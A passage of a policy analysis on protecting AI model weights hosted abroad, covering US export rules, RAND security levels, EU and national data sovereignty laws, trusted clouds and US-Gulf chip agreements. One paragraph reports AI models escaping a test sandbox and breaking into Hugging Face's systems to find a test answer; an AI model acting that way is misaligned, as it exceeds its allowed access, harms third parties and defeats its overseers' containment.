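The storage rule attached its security conditions to a license exception for exports. Under that exception, an American developer would have had to meet them for a copy in Ireland but not for one kept in Virginia. This distinction makes little sense as protection against hackers, who can reach both copies over the internet. The reason may simply be that BIS had no comparable power over domestic storage, which involves no export.

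Anthropic's published policies tie protections to a model's abilities, and its list of planned ASL-3 measures makes no distinction between countries. Thiergart and colleagues say every facility in the SL5 network must meet all of their requirements. Under both approaches, the security level should be the same everywhere. These documents do not show whether labs achieve this in practice, because labs do not publish security levels for individual sites.

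There is good reason to require the same security abroad as at home. RAND warns that attackers can steal the weights from a less secure copy, however well the others are protected. If a developer protects its American data centers to SL4 and a rented one abroad to SL2, a capable attacker will target the rented one.

Staff security is probably the hardest condition to match abroad. Employers in some countries may not be able to check criminal records or monitor employees as closely as in the United States, and the SL5 draft leaves such differences between jurisdictions to a separate document. The draft also questions whether private companies can vet people well enough without a government's help. An American developer may get that help from the US government for its staff in Texas, but the government with the best information about its staff in Abu Dhabi may be the one the developer is worried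 about.

### Cost and time

There are few public estimates of what each level costs. RAND says cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, and its staffing figures give some idea of the scale. A company at SL3 should have a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of its workforce, whichever is larger, and a company at SL4 should have about 100 or more. The higher levels also make operations less convenient. At SL4 the security team can veto product decisions, and at SL5 a company may have to leave a broken service offline because connecting a repair device would be too risky.

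Even a company with enough money needs time to meet security conditions. BIS gave facilities about a year to meet its conditions. The SL5 task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft focuses on measures that take years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features, because companies cannot add these at short notice. A developer's choice of a site abroad now therefore limits the security level that site can reach later.

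Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem, although companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. A company that loses its weights bears the commercial loss, but the public would bear much of the harm if a terrorist group or hostile state used the model. This is the best argument for a government standard, and it applies to domestic sites too.

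### Whether a certificate measures security

Critics object that certification measures paperwork. Auditors check a list of measures once a year, but an attacker can exploit a single weakness on any day. A company might have an excellent written policy on installing security updates and still leave a server exposed for a month between audits.

Events in 2026 have strengthened this objection. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answer to a cybersecurity test. Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports that the head of FedRAMP cited the incident as evidence that companies must be ready to counter attacks faster than human teams can. He told vendors that are slow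 to fix weaknesses that "you shouldn't be selling your software to anyone". If the head of the certificate program thinks speed matters this much, a yearly audit is a weak test of a site that holds valuable weights.

FedRAMP seems to be moving in this direction. A preview of its rule definitions lists a "persistent" assessment alongside the initial one, and new certification classes. One advantage of referring to an outside standard is that FedRAMP can update its requirements much faster than BIS can amend a regulation. However, the reference can go out of date when the labels change.

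RAND, by contrast, did not think a company necessarily had to obtain FedRAMP High certification, though it included the FedRAMP High measures at SL4. It also warned against using its own lists as a compliance standard. It put more emphasis on testing security by trying to steal the weights. At SL4, software inside the protected site constantly attempts to copy itself out, and a team of people searches for other routes. BIS required tests of the building's defenses, but its AI-specific conditions did not include regular attempts to extract the weights.

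A regulator needs evidence it can check from a distance, and an independent auditor's certificate is better evidence than a company's own assurance. Requiring one would also have given BIS a clear reason to refuse a site that had no guards or shared its storage with unrelated parties. A sensible version of paragraph 14 would keep the yearly audit and add unannounced simulated thefts, with results sent to both the regulator and the company.

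## Data sovereignty laws and the powers of the host state

Security conditions restrict where a developer may put a copy of its weights. Data sovereignty laws, however, push developers to host copies in more countries, because customers who may not send data abroad need a model that runs in their own country.

Data residency concerns only where data is stored and sometimes processed. Data localization is a legal ban on moving data out of the country. Data sovereignty, in the sense that matters for hosting, means that no foreign government has legal power over the data. For example, a German bank that keeps its records in Frankfurt with an American cloud company has residency. If German law also forbade a second copy in Ohio, that would be localization. The bank would have sovereignty only if no American court could order the cloud company to hand over the Frankfurt copy.

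Official definitions of digital sovereignty are often vaguer. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) repeats the European Commission research center's definition, "strategic independence in the digital domain" combined with openness to global networks. The narrow definition is easier to test, by asking whose orders the operator has to obey.

### From a residency duty to a copy of the weights

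The usual argument for local hosting can fail at each of its three steps: the data must stay in the country, so the model must run there, so the developer must place its weights there.

A data sovereignty rule may restrict only where data is stored. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. But its guidance allows them to process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. A company could therefore use a model hosted in Singapore to check a payment for fraud.

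If a law also forbids processing data abroad, using a model on that data requires a copy in the territory, but the model does not have to be a foreign closed-weight one. The customer can run an open-weight model, buy from a local developer, or remove the restricted details and send the rest abroad.

The last step fails because the duty falls on the customer. A hospital's residency obligations do not require an American lab to host anything, and the lab may decide that the sales do not justify another copy of the weights. The size of the territory affects that decision, since one data center in Ireland can satisfy an EU-wide rule for 27 countries, while separate national rules would require a copy in each.

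Sovereignty rules can go further than residency rules by specifying who runs the machines. Under a residency rule, the developer's own staff can manage the local copy of the weights. If a law requires a locally owned operator, the developer must entrust them to a foreign company, which is a much bigger concession.

### The European Union and its planned cloud law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows personal data to leave Europe. Articles 44 to 49 set conditions on transfers, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* by the law firm Eubelius. Companies can send data to countries whose protection the European Commission recognizes as adequate, and to others under safeguards such as approved contract clauses. In the *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for transfers to the United States and told exporters to check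 whether foreign law undermines their contracts. The newer EU-US Data Privacy Framework covers American companies that join it. A European company can therefore often lawfully use a model hosted in Virginia.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, would be stricter for public bodies. With narrow exceptions, they could buy only cloud services that national authorities have recognized at one of four assurance levels. These services include AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

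The criteria for the levels appear in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and, for level 4, in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington on Inside Global Tech.

- Level 1 requires an EU-established provider to keep its infrastructure and customer data in the EU, including during processing, unless the public body explicitly asks otherwise.
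- Level 2 adds staff in the EU and an outside audit. Foreign-controlled providers must show that they have prevented foreign access to data, foreign disruption of the service, and most obligations to apply foreign embargoes.
- Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, and staff who are EU citizens. The Commission can make an exception to the ownership condition for approved countries.
- Level 4 has no such exception. The provider must control all the software, and no foreign entity may have effective control over its development.

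The think tank GLOBSEC describes Level 1 as "essentially a data residency requirement". A Spanish city buying a chatbot would need one that ran in the EU, but an American company could supply it from its own Irish data center through a European subsidiary. Level 1 also excludes providers controlled from a country whose laws make companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so this clause would probably exclude Chinese-owned clouds but not American ones.

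The Commission wanted higher levels because data localization had only partly met the public sector's needs. Level 2 would apply to around a fifth of public-sector workloads, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The firm considers level 3 closed to an American company acting alone, because American law reaches the company's data wherever it is. Export law looks like an equally serious obstacle. The Commission may not approve a country that can oblige a provider to apply embargoes illegitimate under European law, and the US storage rule could have created this conflict.

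The two systems would also have differed on which hosts were acceptable. Only 10 of the 27 EU members were listed countries under the storage rule. A Polish-owned host could have qualified for level 3, but BIS would have presumed against letting it receive the most advanced American weights.

Member states would decide every two years which public activities need levels 2 to 4, and the Commission could overrule them. A public body could still buy an unrecognized service if no adequate recognized one existed or if compliance were disproportionately expensive. That exception could matter a great deal for AI if recognized providers had no comparable models to offer. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) conclude that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up a European alternative. The Parliament's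 researchers report that other critics, mostly from outside the EU, object that the law is discriminatory.

It was still a proposal on November 18, 2026, and would apply only a year after entering into force, so it cannot bind anyone before the end of 2027.

### France, India, the Emirates and China

Article 31 of France's 2024 SREN law requires state bodies to protect their sensitive cloud data from foreign laws, according to Richard (2025), *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate. Providers can demonstrate that protection with SecNumCloud, a qualification from the national cybersecurity agency. The qualification requires storage and processing in the EU and caps non-European ownership at 24 percent per owner and 39 percent in total.

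Google's public affairs director for cloud told a National Assembly inquiry in May 2026 that SecNumCloud excluded the company by construction (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Google instead supplies technology to S3NS, which the French defense firm Thales controls.

French auditors found that qualified services cost 25 to 40 percent more than the same provider's ordinary ones. A bill proposed extending the protection to all public data, but a Senate committee, partly because of this cost, limited the extension to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and delayed the start until 2030.

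India's general data law of 2023 allows transfers abroad unless the government has restricted transfers to the destination country. Under rules issued in November 2025, the government can also require the most significant companies to keep specified data in India. The United Arab Emirates' general data law permits transfers under conditions, but its 2019 law on health information forbids storing, processing or transferring such information outside the country, except where the health minister allows it.

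Since 2017, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and "important" data on the mainland. They need a government security assessment before providing it to anyone abroad, and other companies need one above certain volumes. The authorities treat remote access from abroad as an export, so letting a model in California process a Chinese hospital's records raises the same legal issue as shipping the records there on disks. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

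| Regime | What has to stay | Could a customer use a model abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Nothing as such | Yes, with an approved destination or safeguards |
| EU planned cloud law, level 1 | Public bodies' cloud data, its processing and the infrastructure | Only if the public body explicitly asks for it |
| France, sensitive state data | Storage and processing, under European control | Generally no |
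| India, payment data | Storage | Yes, if the foreign copy is gone within a day |
| UAE, health data | Storage and processing | Only under a ministerial exception |
| China, critical infrastructure | Storage of personal and important data | Only after a government assessment |

The UAE health law and the French rule come closest to requiring a local copy of a model. Only the French rule also determines who may own the operator.

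### Laws that follow the company

The American CLOUD Act is the standard example of why storing data in a country does not by itself protect it from foreign governments. Congress passed it in 2018, after Microsoft had resisted a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Section 103, as Richard's report summarizes it, lets the US government compel a communications or remote computing provider to preserve, back up or disclose communications and customer records in the provider's "possession, custody or control", whether or not they are in the United States. The authorities need a warrant from a judge, with probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction.

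Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American agencies to collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without individual warrants, even when the servers are abroad.

Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate on June 10, 2025 illustrates that data stored in one country can still be subject to another country's laws. Senators asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French approval. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it." The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the French public purchasing body, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

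Carniaux also said that Microsoft contested unfounded requests and that its transparency reports showed no European company affected in recent years. His colleague Pierre Lagarde said that European customers' data had stayed in the EU under contract since January 2025, even during processing. These statements can all be true, because Microsoft could promise where the data would be even though Carniaux could not promise what an American judge would order.

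Microsoft's French president was more combative at the 2026 National Assembly hearing. She testified that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities, and pointed out that the EU's own "e-evidence" regulation lets a member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored. European prosecutors now have a power similar to the American one that Europeans object to, although the regulation has no counterpart to Section 702.

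Microsoft also says it does not hand over customers' encryption keys. Encryption protects stored files well if only the customer has the key. It helps less with AI, because the server usually has to decrypt a question to answer it.

### Whether these laws reach the weights

Legislators wrote most of these laws for customer records, but the laws can also cover weights, depending on who stores them and on whose behalf. If a French developer rents storage from an American cloud company, the weights are the cloud company's customer data, and the CLOUD Act could apply. The warrant requirement still makes the act a poor way to obtain a model, since weights are seldom evidence of a crime outside a trade-secrets case. Whether weights are customer data doesn't matter when an American developer holds its own, because U.S. courts can order it to produce a copy from anywhere.

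Weights can also contain personal data. In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators jointly rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To claim that a model is anonymous, a developer has to show that the chance of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that language models do not store personal data. If the stricter view prevails, a European hospital that fine-tunes an American model on patient records may create weights that it cannot freely send back to America. The original weights would not face this restriction unless they too contained Europeans' personal data.

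European law also offers weights some protection. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act obliges cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when this would conflict with European or national law. Weights probably count as non-personal data. An American developer with a copy in a French cloud could invoke the article against an order from the Chinese government, but not against one from a French court.

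It is unclear whether model weights count as software under level 4 of the planned cloud law. The law's annexes use an existing definition of software that refers to computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. If regulators count weights as software anyway, no closed American model could be part of a level 4 service, even on French machines with French staff. If they do not, a defense ministry could buy a service at the highest assurance level even though only an American company knows how to update its central component.

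### What a host state can do to weights on its soil

These laws all either allow or block access to data across borders. The host state can act more directly, because its police can reach the machines and at least some of the staff.

The host state's most ordinary power is the search warrant. Police can copy a disk or order an administrator to do so, and an employee who refuses may face prosecution. Encryption protects the weights on seized disks if the disks are switched off and the key is abroad. A machine serving users is much more exposed because it holds the decrypted weights, and an operator that can restart it can often obtain the key.

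A secret order is worse for the developer because the developer may never learn that a copy exists, and so has no reason to change its security or warn its government. Richard cites China's intelligence law, which obliges citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services. Democracies have secret powers too. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers, with a judge's approval, issue a notice requiring a company to maintain the ability to give access to data, and the company may not reveal the notice.

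A state can also nationalize the operator or take control of its decisions. Investment treaties usually promise compensation, but the state would still have the model. Democratic governments also intervene in this way. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker, because it feared that know-how would leave Europe. It suspended the order that November.

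Customs officers can stop chips from leaving the country, but a developer can usually delete model weights remotely and still have other copies at home. The host state's most useful order would therefore forbid deletion. Such orders are a familiar legal tool, as the CLOUD Act's powers to preserve and back up data show. A local operator under one would have to keep the weights during the legal dispute.

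An export ban matters most for a model trained in the country, because there may be no copy abroad. China has come closest to such a ban. In August 2020 it added technology for personalized recommendations, along with some AI interface technology such as speech recognition, to its list of exports that need a license. The change gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok, whose Chinese owner was then under American pressure to sell. The list names technologies and does not mention weights, but a trained recommender would be hard to separate from the technology it embodies. Chinese companies still publish the weights of many language models, so the government evidently does not use the list to stop model exports in general.

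The EU proposal includes a rule that applies earlier, at the training stage. From level 2 upward, nobody could use data generated by a public body's use of the service to train or fine-tune a foreign-operated AI system. This would keep European public data out of foreign weights.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a facility that holds one country's data in another country and is legally protected from the host state's authorities. Estonia opened the best-known example under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg. It keeps copies of important state registers, such as the land and population registers, in a data center run by the Luxembourg government. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without permission, and the premises are exempt from search and requisition. The two countries needed a separate agreement because diplomatic law did not clearly cover a server room without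 diplomats.

Estonia wanted its government to keep functioning if an enemy occupied the country. Ukraine faced that danger in 2022, when Microsoft helped move Ukrainian state data to data centers elsewhere in Europe, according to testimony by the company's French president. A strict localization law would have kept the data in Ukraine, within range of Russian missiles.

Bahrain has adopted, and Saudi Arabia has proposed, rules that attract business by placing some data hosted on their territory under foreign law. Under a 2018 Bahraini decree, the content that foreign customers keep in Bahraini data centers falls under the law of their home countries. Saudi Arabia's regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would allow three arrangements. A foreign government could have a facility for its own use, an operator could run one under a foreign country's law by agreement with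 that country, or a provider could host individual customers' content under a chosen foreign law.

An American developer could not copy Estonia's arrangement directly, because Estonia was protecting state archives and the developer's weights are private property. The two other Saudi forms, or a law like Bahrain's, would fit better, since weights on rented machines are customer content. Under any of these, the host state would give up its ordinary legal power to order the operator to hand over the weights, so it could no longer lawfully obtain them by warrant or secret order. This has some value, particularly for an operator, whose staff could then refuse such demands without breaking local law.

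A data embassy's legal protection depends on the host country keeping its word. Estonia can rely on Luxembourg, a fellow member of the EU and NATO, and would still have its registers if Luxembourg broke the agreement. A developer, however, needs its weights to stay secret, and a single violation would be enough to end that secrecy permanently. Immunity from local law also would not stop a hacker or a bribed technician. Developers therefore have the least reason to want a data embassy in the countries most likely to honor the agreement.

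A data embassy also does not give the host's own citizens sovereignty over their data. If a Saudi hospital sent records to a model in an American-law facility in Riyadh, the data would stay in the kingdom, but American courts would have the stronger claim to it. A developer that also wanted to serve Saudi ministries might need a second copy of the model outside the embassy, under Saudi law.

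## Trusted clouds and agreements between governments

Few countries offer a data embassy, so companies and governments usually try to limit foreign governments' power over a data center through its ownership, staff, encryption keys and contracts. A cloud service that limits a particular foreign government's power in these ways is a trusted cloud, which companies often sell as a "sovereign cloud".

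Most customers buy a trusted cloud to protect their data, while the developer of a closed model wants to protect its weights. These two aims conflict. A customer is safest from its supplier when the machines are in the customer's own building and run without the supplier's help, but the supplier has then given someone else a complete copy of the model and can no longer see what happens to it.

### Four ways to host a closed model abroad

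A developer can have its own cluster abroad, meaning a large group of connected chips reserved for its models. The best-known example is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'*, the launch statement of May 22, 2025, on the official website of the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, lists six partners: the Emirati AI company G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi's Stargate UAE project*. The research group Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, thinks G42 probably owns the chips too. If so, OpenAI would control the model but G42 would own the hardware, so the cluster would not be fully OpenAI's own.

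An American cloud company can instead offer models from one of its foreign regions, which are groups of data centers serving a particular area. Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It separated this region from its others, runs it through German subsidiaries, and lets only staff who live in the EU operate it. Amazon also gave those staff access to a copy of the source code, so that they could maintain the service without support from the United States.

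A cloud region's list of available models does not show where the weights are stored. In their ordinary regions, Amazon and Microsoft both offer settings that can send a request to another region with spare capacity. A customer in Frankfurt may have a request processed in Stockholm or, on Microsoft's "global" setting, almost anywhere. Amazon's sovereign region is cut off from the others, so any model it offers has to run on weights stored there. The closed models available when it opened included Amazon's own Nova family. This was an easy decision for Amazon because it was only giving its weights to its own subsidiary, whereas an outside developer would have to agree to another copy of its weights.

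A locally owned company can also run American cloud software itself. In France, S3NS does this with Google's software, and Bleu, owned by the telecom company Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini, does it with Microsoft's. France's cybersecurity agency gave S3NS the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. S3NS inspects Google's software updates before installing them. A qualified service could not pass customers' questions to Google's own data centers, so S3NS's customers could use Google's closed Gemini models only if Google put the weights on machines run by S3NS.

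OpenAI has agreed to a similar arrangement in Germany. In September 2025, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for the German public sector, planned for 2026 and hosted by SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud. Delos runs Microsoft's cloud software in German data centers, and SAP planned to give it 4,000 AI chips. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft would operate the machines that served OpenAI's models.

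A disconnected, or "air-gapped", installation gives the customer the most independence. Google Distributed Cloud has a version that never needs a connection to Google or the internet, and Google made Gemini available on it in August 2025. NATO's communications agency ordered such a system that November for a training and analysis center. Because the system has no outside connection, the model weights have to be stored on the premises. To protect them, Google relies on its contract and on confidential computing, a hardware protection meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading the weights.

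| | Stargate UAE | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS | Google's air-gapped cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Developer's cluster | US company's foreign region | Local partner with US software | Installation at the customer's site |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Amazon's German subsidiaries | S3NS | The customer, Google or a contractor |
| Encryption keys | Not public | Amazon's key service, with keys the customer can manage | S3NS or the customer | The customer |
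| Staff allowed in | Rules not public | EU residents | S3NS's staff | People the customer clears |
| Governing law | Emirati law, and US law for the American operators | German and EU law, and US law through the parent | French and EU law | Law of the customer's country |
| Who can switch it off | OpenAI, Oracle or the UAE | Amazon or the German authorities | S3NS; Google can withhold updates | The customer; Google can withhold updates |
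| Closed models | OpenAI's | Amazon's Nova at opening | Only those Google agrees to install | Gemini |
| Where the weights are | Abu Dhabi, once the site answers users | Brandenburg | France, if Google installs them | The customer's premises |

The host country's law applies in all four arrangements, so its police can use the powers described in the previous section. US export law also applies to the American equipment and software used in them.

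Under the EU's proposed assurance levels, Amazon's European region could aim for level 2 and S3NS for level 3. Neither could reach level 4, because Google and Amazon's American parent develop most of the software.

An air gap protects the weights well against hackers, who would need someone inside to carry the file out. It protects them much less against the customer, who controls the guards, the keys and the building. A developer might reasonably accept this arrangement with NATO but not with a government it trusts less.

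### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The Gulf states wanted large data centers with American chips before the US government had decided how far to trust them. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), a US House committee had found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research.

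To reassure the Americans, G42 said it would remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and it gave up its Chinese investments. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that a fund overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, took over those investments, so his links to China may not have weakened even though the company's had.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, each of which gives security assurances to its own government. Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer identity checks. G42 must comply with American rules as they change and must not let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models.

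Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42, the Emirati national security adviser's company, and enforce them through arbitration in London, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Microsoft would not have to sue in Emirati courts, and it could seize G42's assets in many countries. Financial penalties are a sensible remedy for most breaches of contract but a weak one for stolen weights, because G42 could pay in full and the copy would still exist.

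Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a full briefing and doubted that the safeguards would keep out Chinese espionage. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response.

The US government attached conditions when it licensed chips for a Microsoft-run data center in the UAE in September 2024. According to Axios, Microsoft had to keep out staff from arms-embargoed countries and people on the Entity List. The ban covered anyone physically in China, the Chinese government, and employees of any organization headquartered there. Nobody from an arms-embargoed country could use the chips to train models. Like paragraph 18 of the later AI Diffusion Rule, the reported conditions did not exclude people who had worked for the host state.

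### The agreements of 2025

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership". The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) promises a 5-gigawatt group of data centers that will meet "robust US security standards", and a working group within 30 days.

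According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, American companies would operate the data centers, and only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers would get the computing power. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that, in return, the UAE agreed to finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own.

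The announcement came before the two sides had settled the security terms. In June, five people briefed on the project told Reuters that American officials had not decided what conditions to put on the chips or how to enforce the agreement. Two of them expected a ban on Chinese technology and limits on hiring Chinese nationals, according to The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*.

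The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, described the UAE's part of the agreement as a "Regulated Technology Environment". In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, he says approved Emirati organizations will follow strict physical and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments.

Saudi Arabia made a similar but looser set of deals. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November the two governments signed a Strategic AI Partnership, and the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips or their equivalent. The department described the security and reporting conditions only in general terms. Humain now plans more than 6 gigawatts of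 capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

### The rule of July 2026

BIS went much further for the UAE on July 10, 2026, with a rule that appears in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule lets approved recipients in the UAE import advanced AI chips without a license. The company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the approved list. Everyone else in the country still needs a license.

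The list has three parts. Emirati government agencies qualify, but state-owned corporations and government contractors do not. Certain American AI companies qualify along with their subsidiaries, which can also import some security equipment without a license, such as thermal imaging cameras to guard data centers. The third part is two Emirati AI companies that BIS approved. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among the companies that no longer need licenses.

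The two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. If a new registered office in Delaware is enough, the condition is a formality. If BIS means American control, Sheikh Tahnoon would have to give up control of G42, the company at the center of the UAE's AI plans. The storage rule's ultimate-parent test would be much harder for G42 to pass.

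Approved companies also remain bound by Part 744 of the regulations. The November 2026 rule on remote computing adds a similar restriction, so G42 would presumably still need a license for chips it knew would supply significant computing power to a Chinese company.

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent list. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restored the license requirement for chips going to Country Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia. The July rule took the UAE out of that group. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's treatment to become the template if Washington offers other Gulf states something similar.

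### What is public about the weights

Public documents about the Gulf agreements cover chips in much more detail than weights. The clearest early statement about weights came in May 2024, when Brad Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the G42 deal could include exporting them, though he gave no firm date. Smith said that developers could not yet encrypt weights while a model was running and that promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was therefore considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center for the chips and weights, with its own entry restrictions.

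In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. By then it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there, and new licenses allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft did not say in its statement where any weights were stored.

The location of OpenAI's models is fairly easy to infer. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it would process some Emirati customers' requests to its Copilot assistant inside the UAE from early 2026. Copilot relies mainly on OpenAI's models, so this would require copies of their weights in the country.

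The inference is weaker for Anthropic, whose models ran outside Microsoft's own data centers when Microsoft added them to Copilot in September 2025. Microsoft's chips in the UAE could have run the surrounding software while Anthropic's weights stayed elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* does not mention weights either. It says the site could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius, an area with up to half the world's population, and that the UAE will enable ChatGPT nationwide. Serving those users from Abu Dhabi would require hosting model weights there. OpenAI could limit its exposure by keeping its most capable models in the United States and running only smaller ones in Abu Dhabi, but it has not announced such a policy.

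Between July and November 2026, G42 could import advanced chips without a license, while the unenforced storage rule still contained a presumption against letting it have the most advanced closed weights. Since the rule was repealed, any limits on the weights must ordinarily come from the companies' contracts, conditions attached to earlier licenses, or a BIS order to a particular company.

G42 is also building a monitoring system for American officials, the "Common Operating Picture". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that uses cryptography to track every token and workload on G42's clusters and checks that only authorized users have access. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, welcomed it as a voluntary step. The system is meant to detect unauthorized use, such as a Chinese company renting chips under another name, but it might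 not detect an administrator copying the weights. It is nearly the opposite of a European trusted cloud, because it gives a foreign government more insight into what customers do.

### Progress and the Iranian attacks

The first advanced Nvidia chips arrived in the UAE by May 2026, according to Ambassador Al Otaiba. Stargate UAE was still under construction. On November 18, Epoch AI estimated that none of its capacity was running and projected that the first 200 megawatts would start in December. It expected the full gigawatt in about January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. These dates are uncertain, partly because Epoch's latest satellite image of the site was a year old.

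The war with Iran had changed plans for the rest of the campus. After the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

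In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been a target.

Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was revising its plan for the campus. The original design put all 5 gigawatts on one site of 10 square miles. Four people familiar with the matter said the UAE would now probably spread the data centers across the country. The first gigawatt would stay where it was, with some added protection against air attack. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned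 and that it continually reviewed the details.

Destroying a data center does not usually expose the weights, and the developer has other copies. The developer loses computing capacity, and customers who depended on the site lose their service. Legal protections such as Bahrain's decree on foreign customers' data do not protect a site from drone attacks.

However, the UAE's new plan may make the weights harder to protect. Five smaller sites are a harder target for missiles than one large campus, but if all of them run the models for users, each needs guards, vetted staff and its own copy of the weights. The UAE could avoid a conflict with RAND's SL3 condition on central storage by using some sites only for work that does not need closed weights.

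### Who gains leverage

Supporters of the Gulf agreements argue that the deals tie the partners to American technology and safeguards. G42 removed Huawei equipment to get American chips, and the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China. Al Otaiba says the country is "not hedging". The analyst Mohammed Soliman, whom the UAE Embassy quotes, argues that a Gulf AI industry aligned with American firms would help the United States outcompete China's efforts to spread its own AI across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

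The need for new chips supports this argument. Chips wear out and become outdated, so a host that wants to stay near the frontier needs new US approval every few years. G42, for example, has to renew or replace its approval by April 2027. The United States has no comparable leverage over weights once the host has a copy, though a copied model also falls behind as developers release better ones.

Critics answer that the agreements also strengthen the host. The storage rule of January 2025 did not allow even vetted Emirati companies to keep the most advanced weights in the UAE. Eighteen months later, BIS let two Emirati companies receive chips without a license before they had met the condition that they become American companies.

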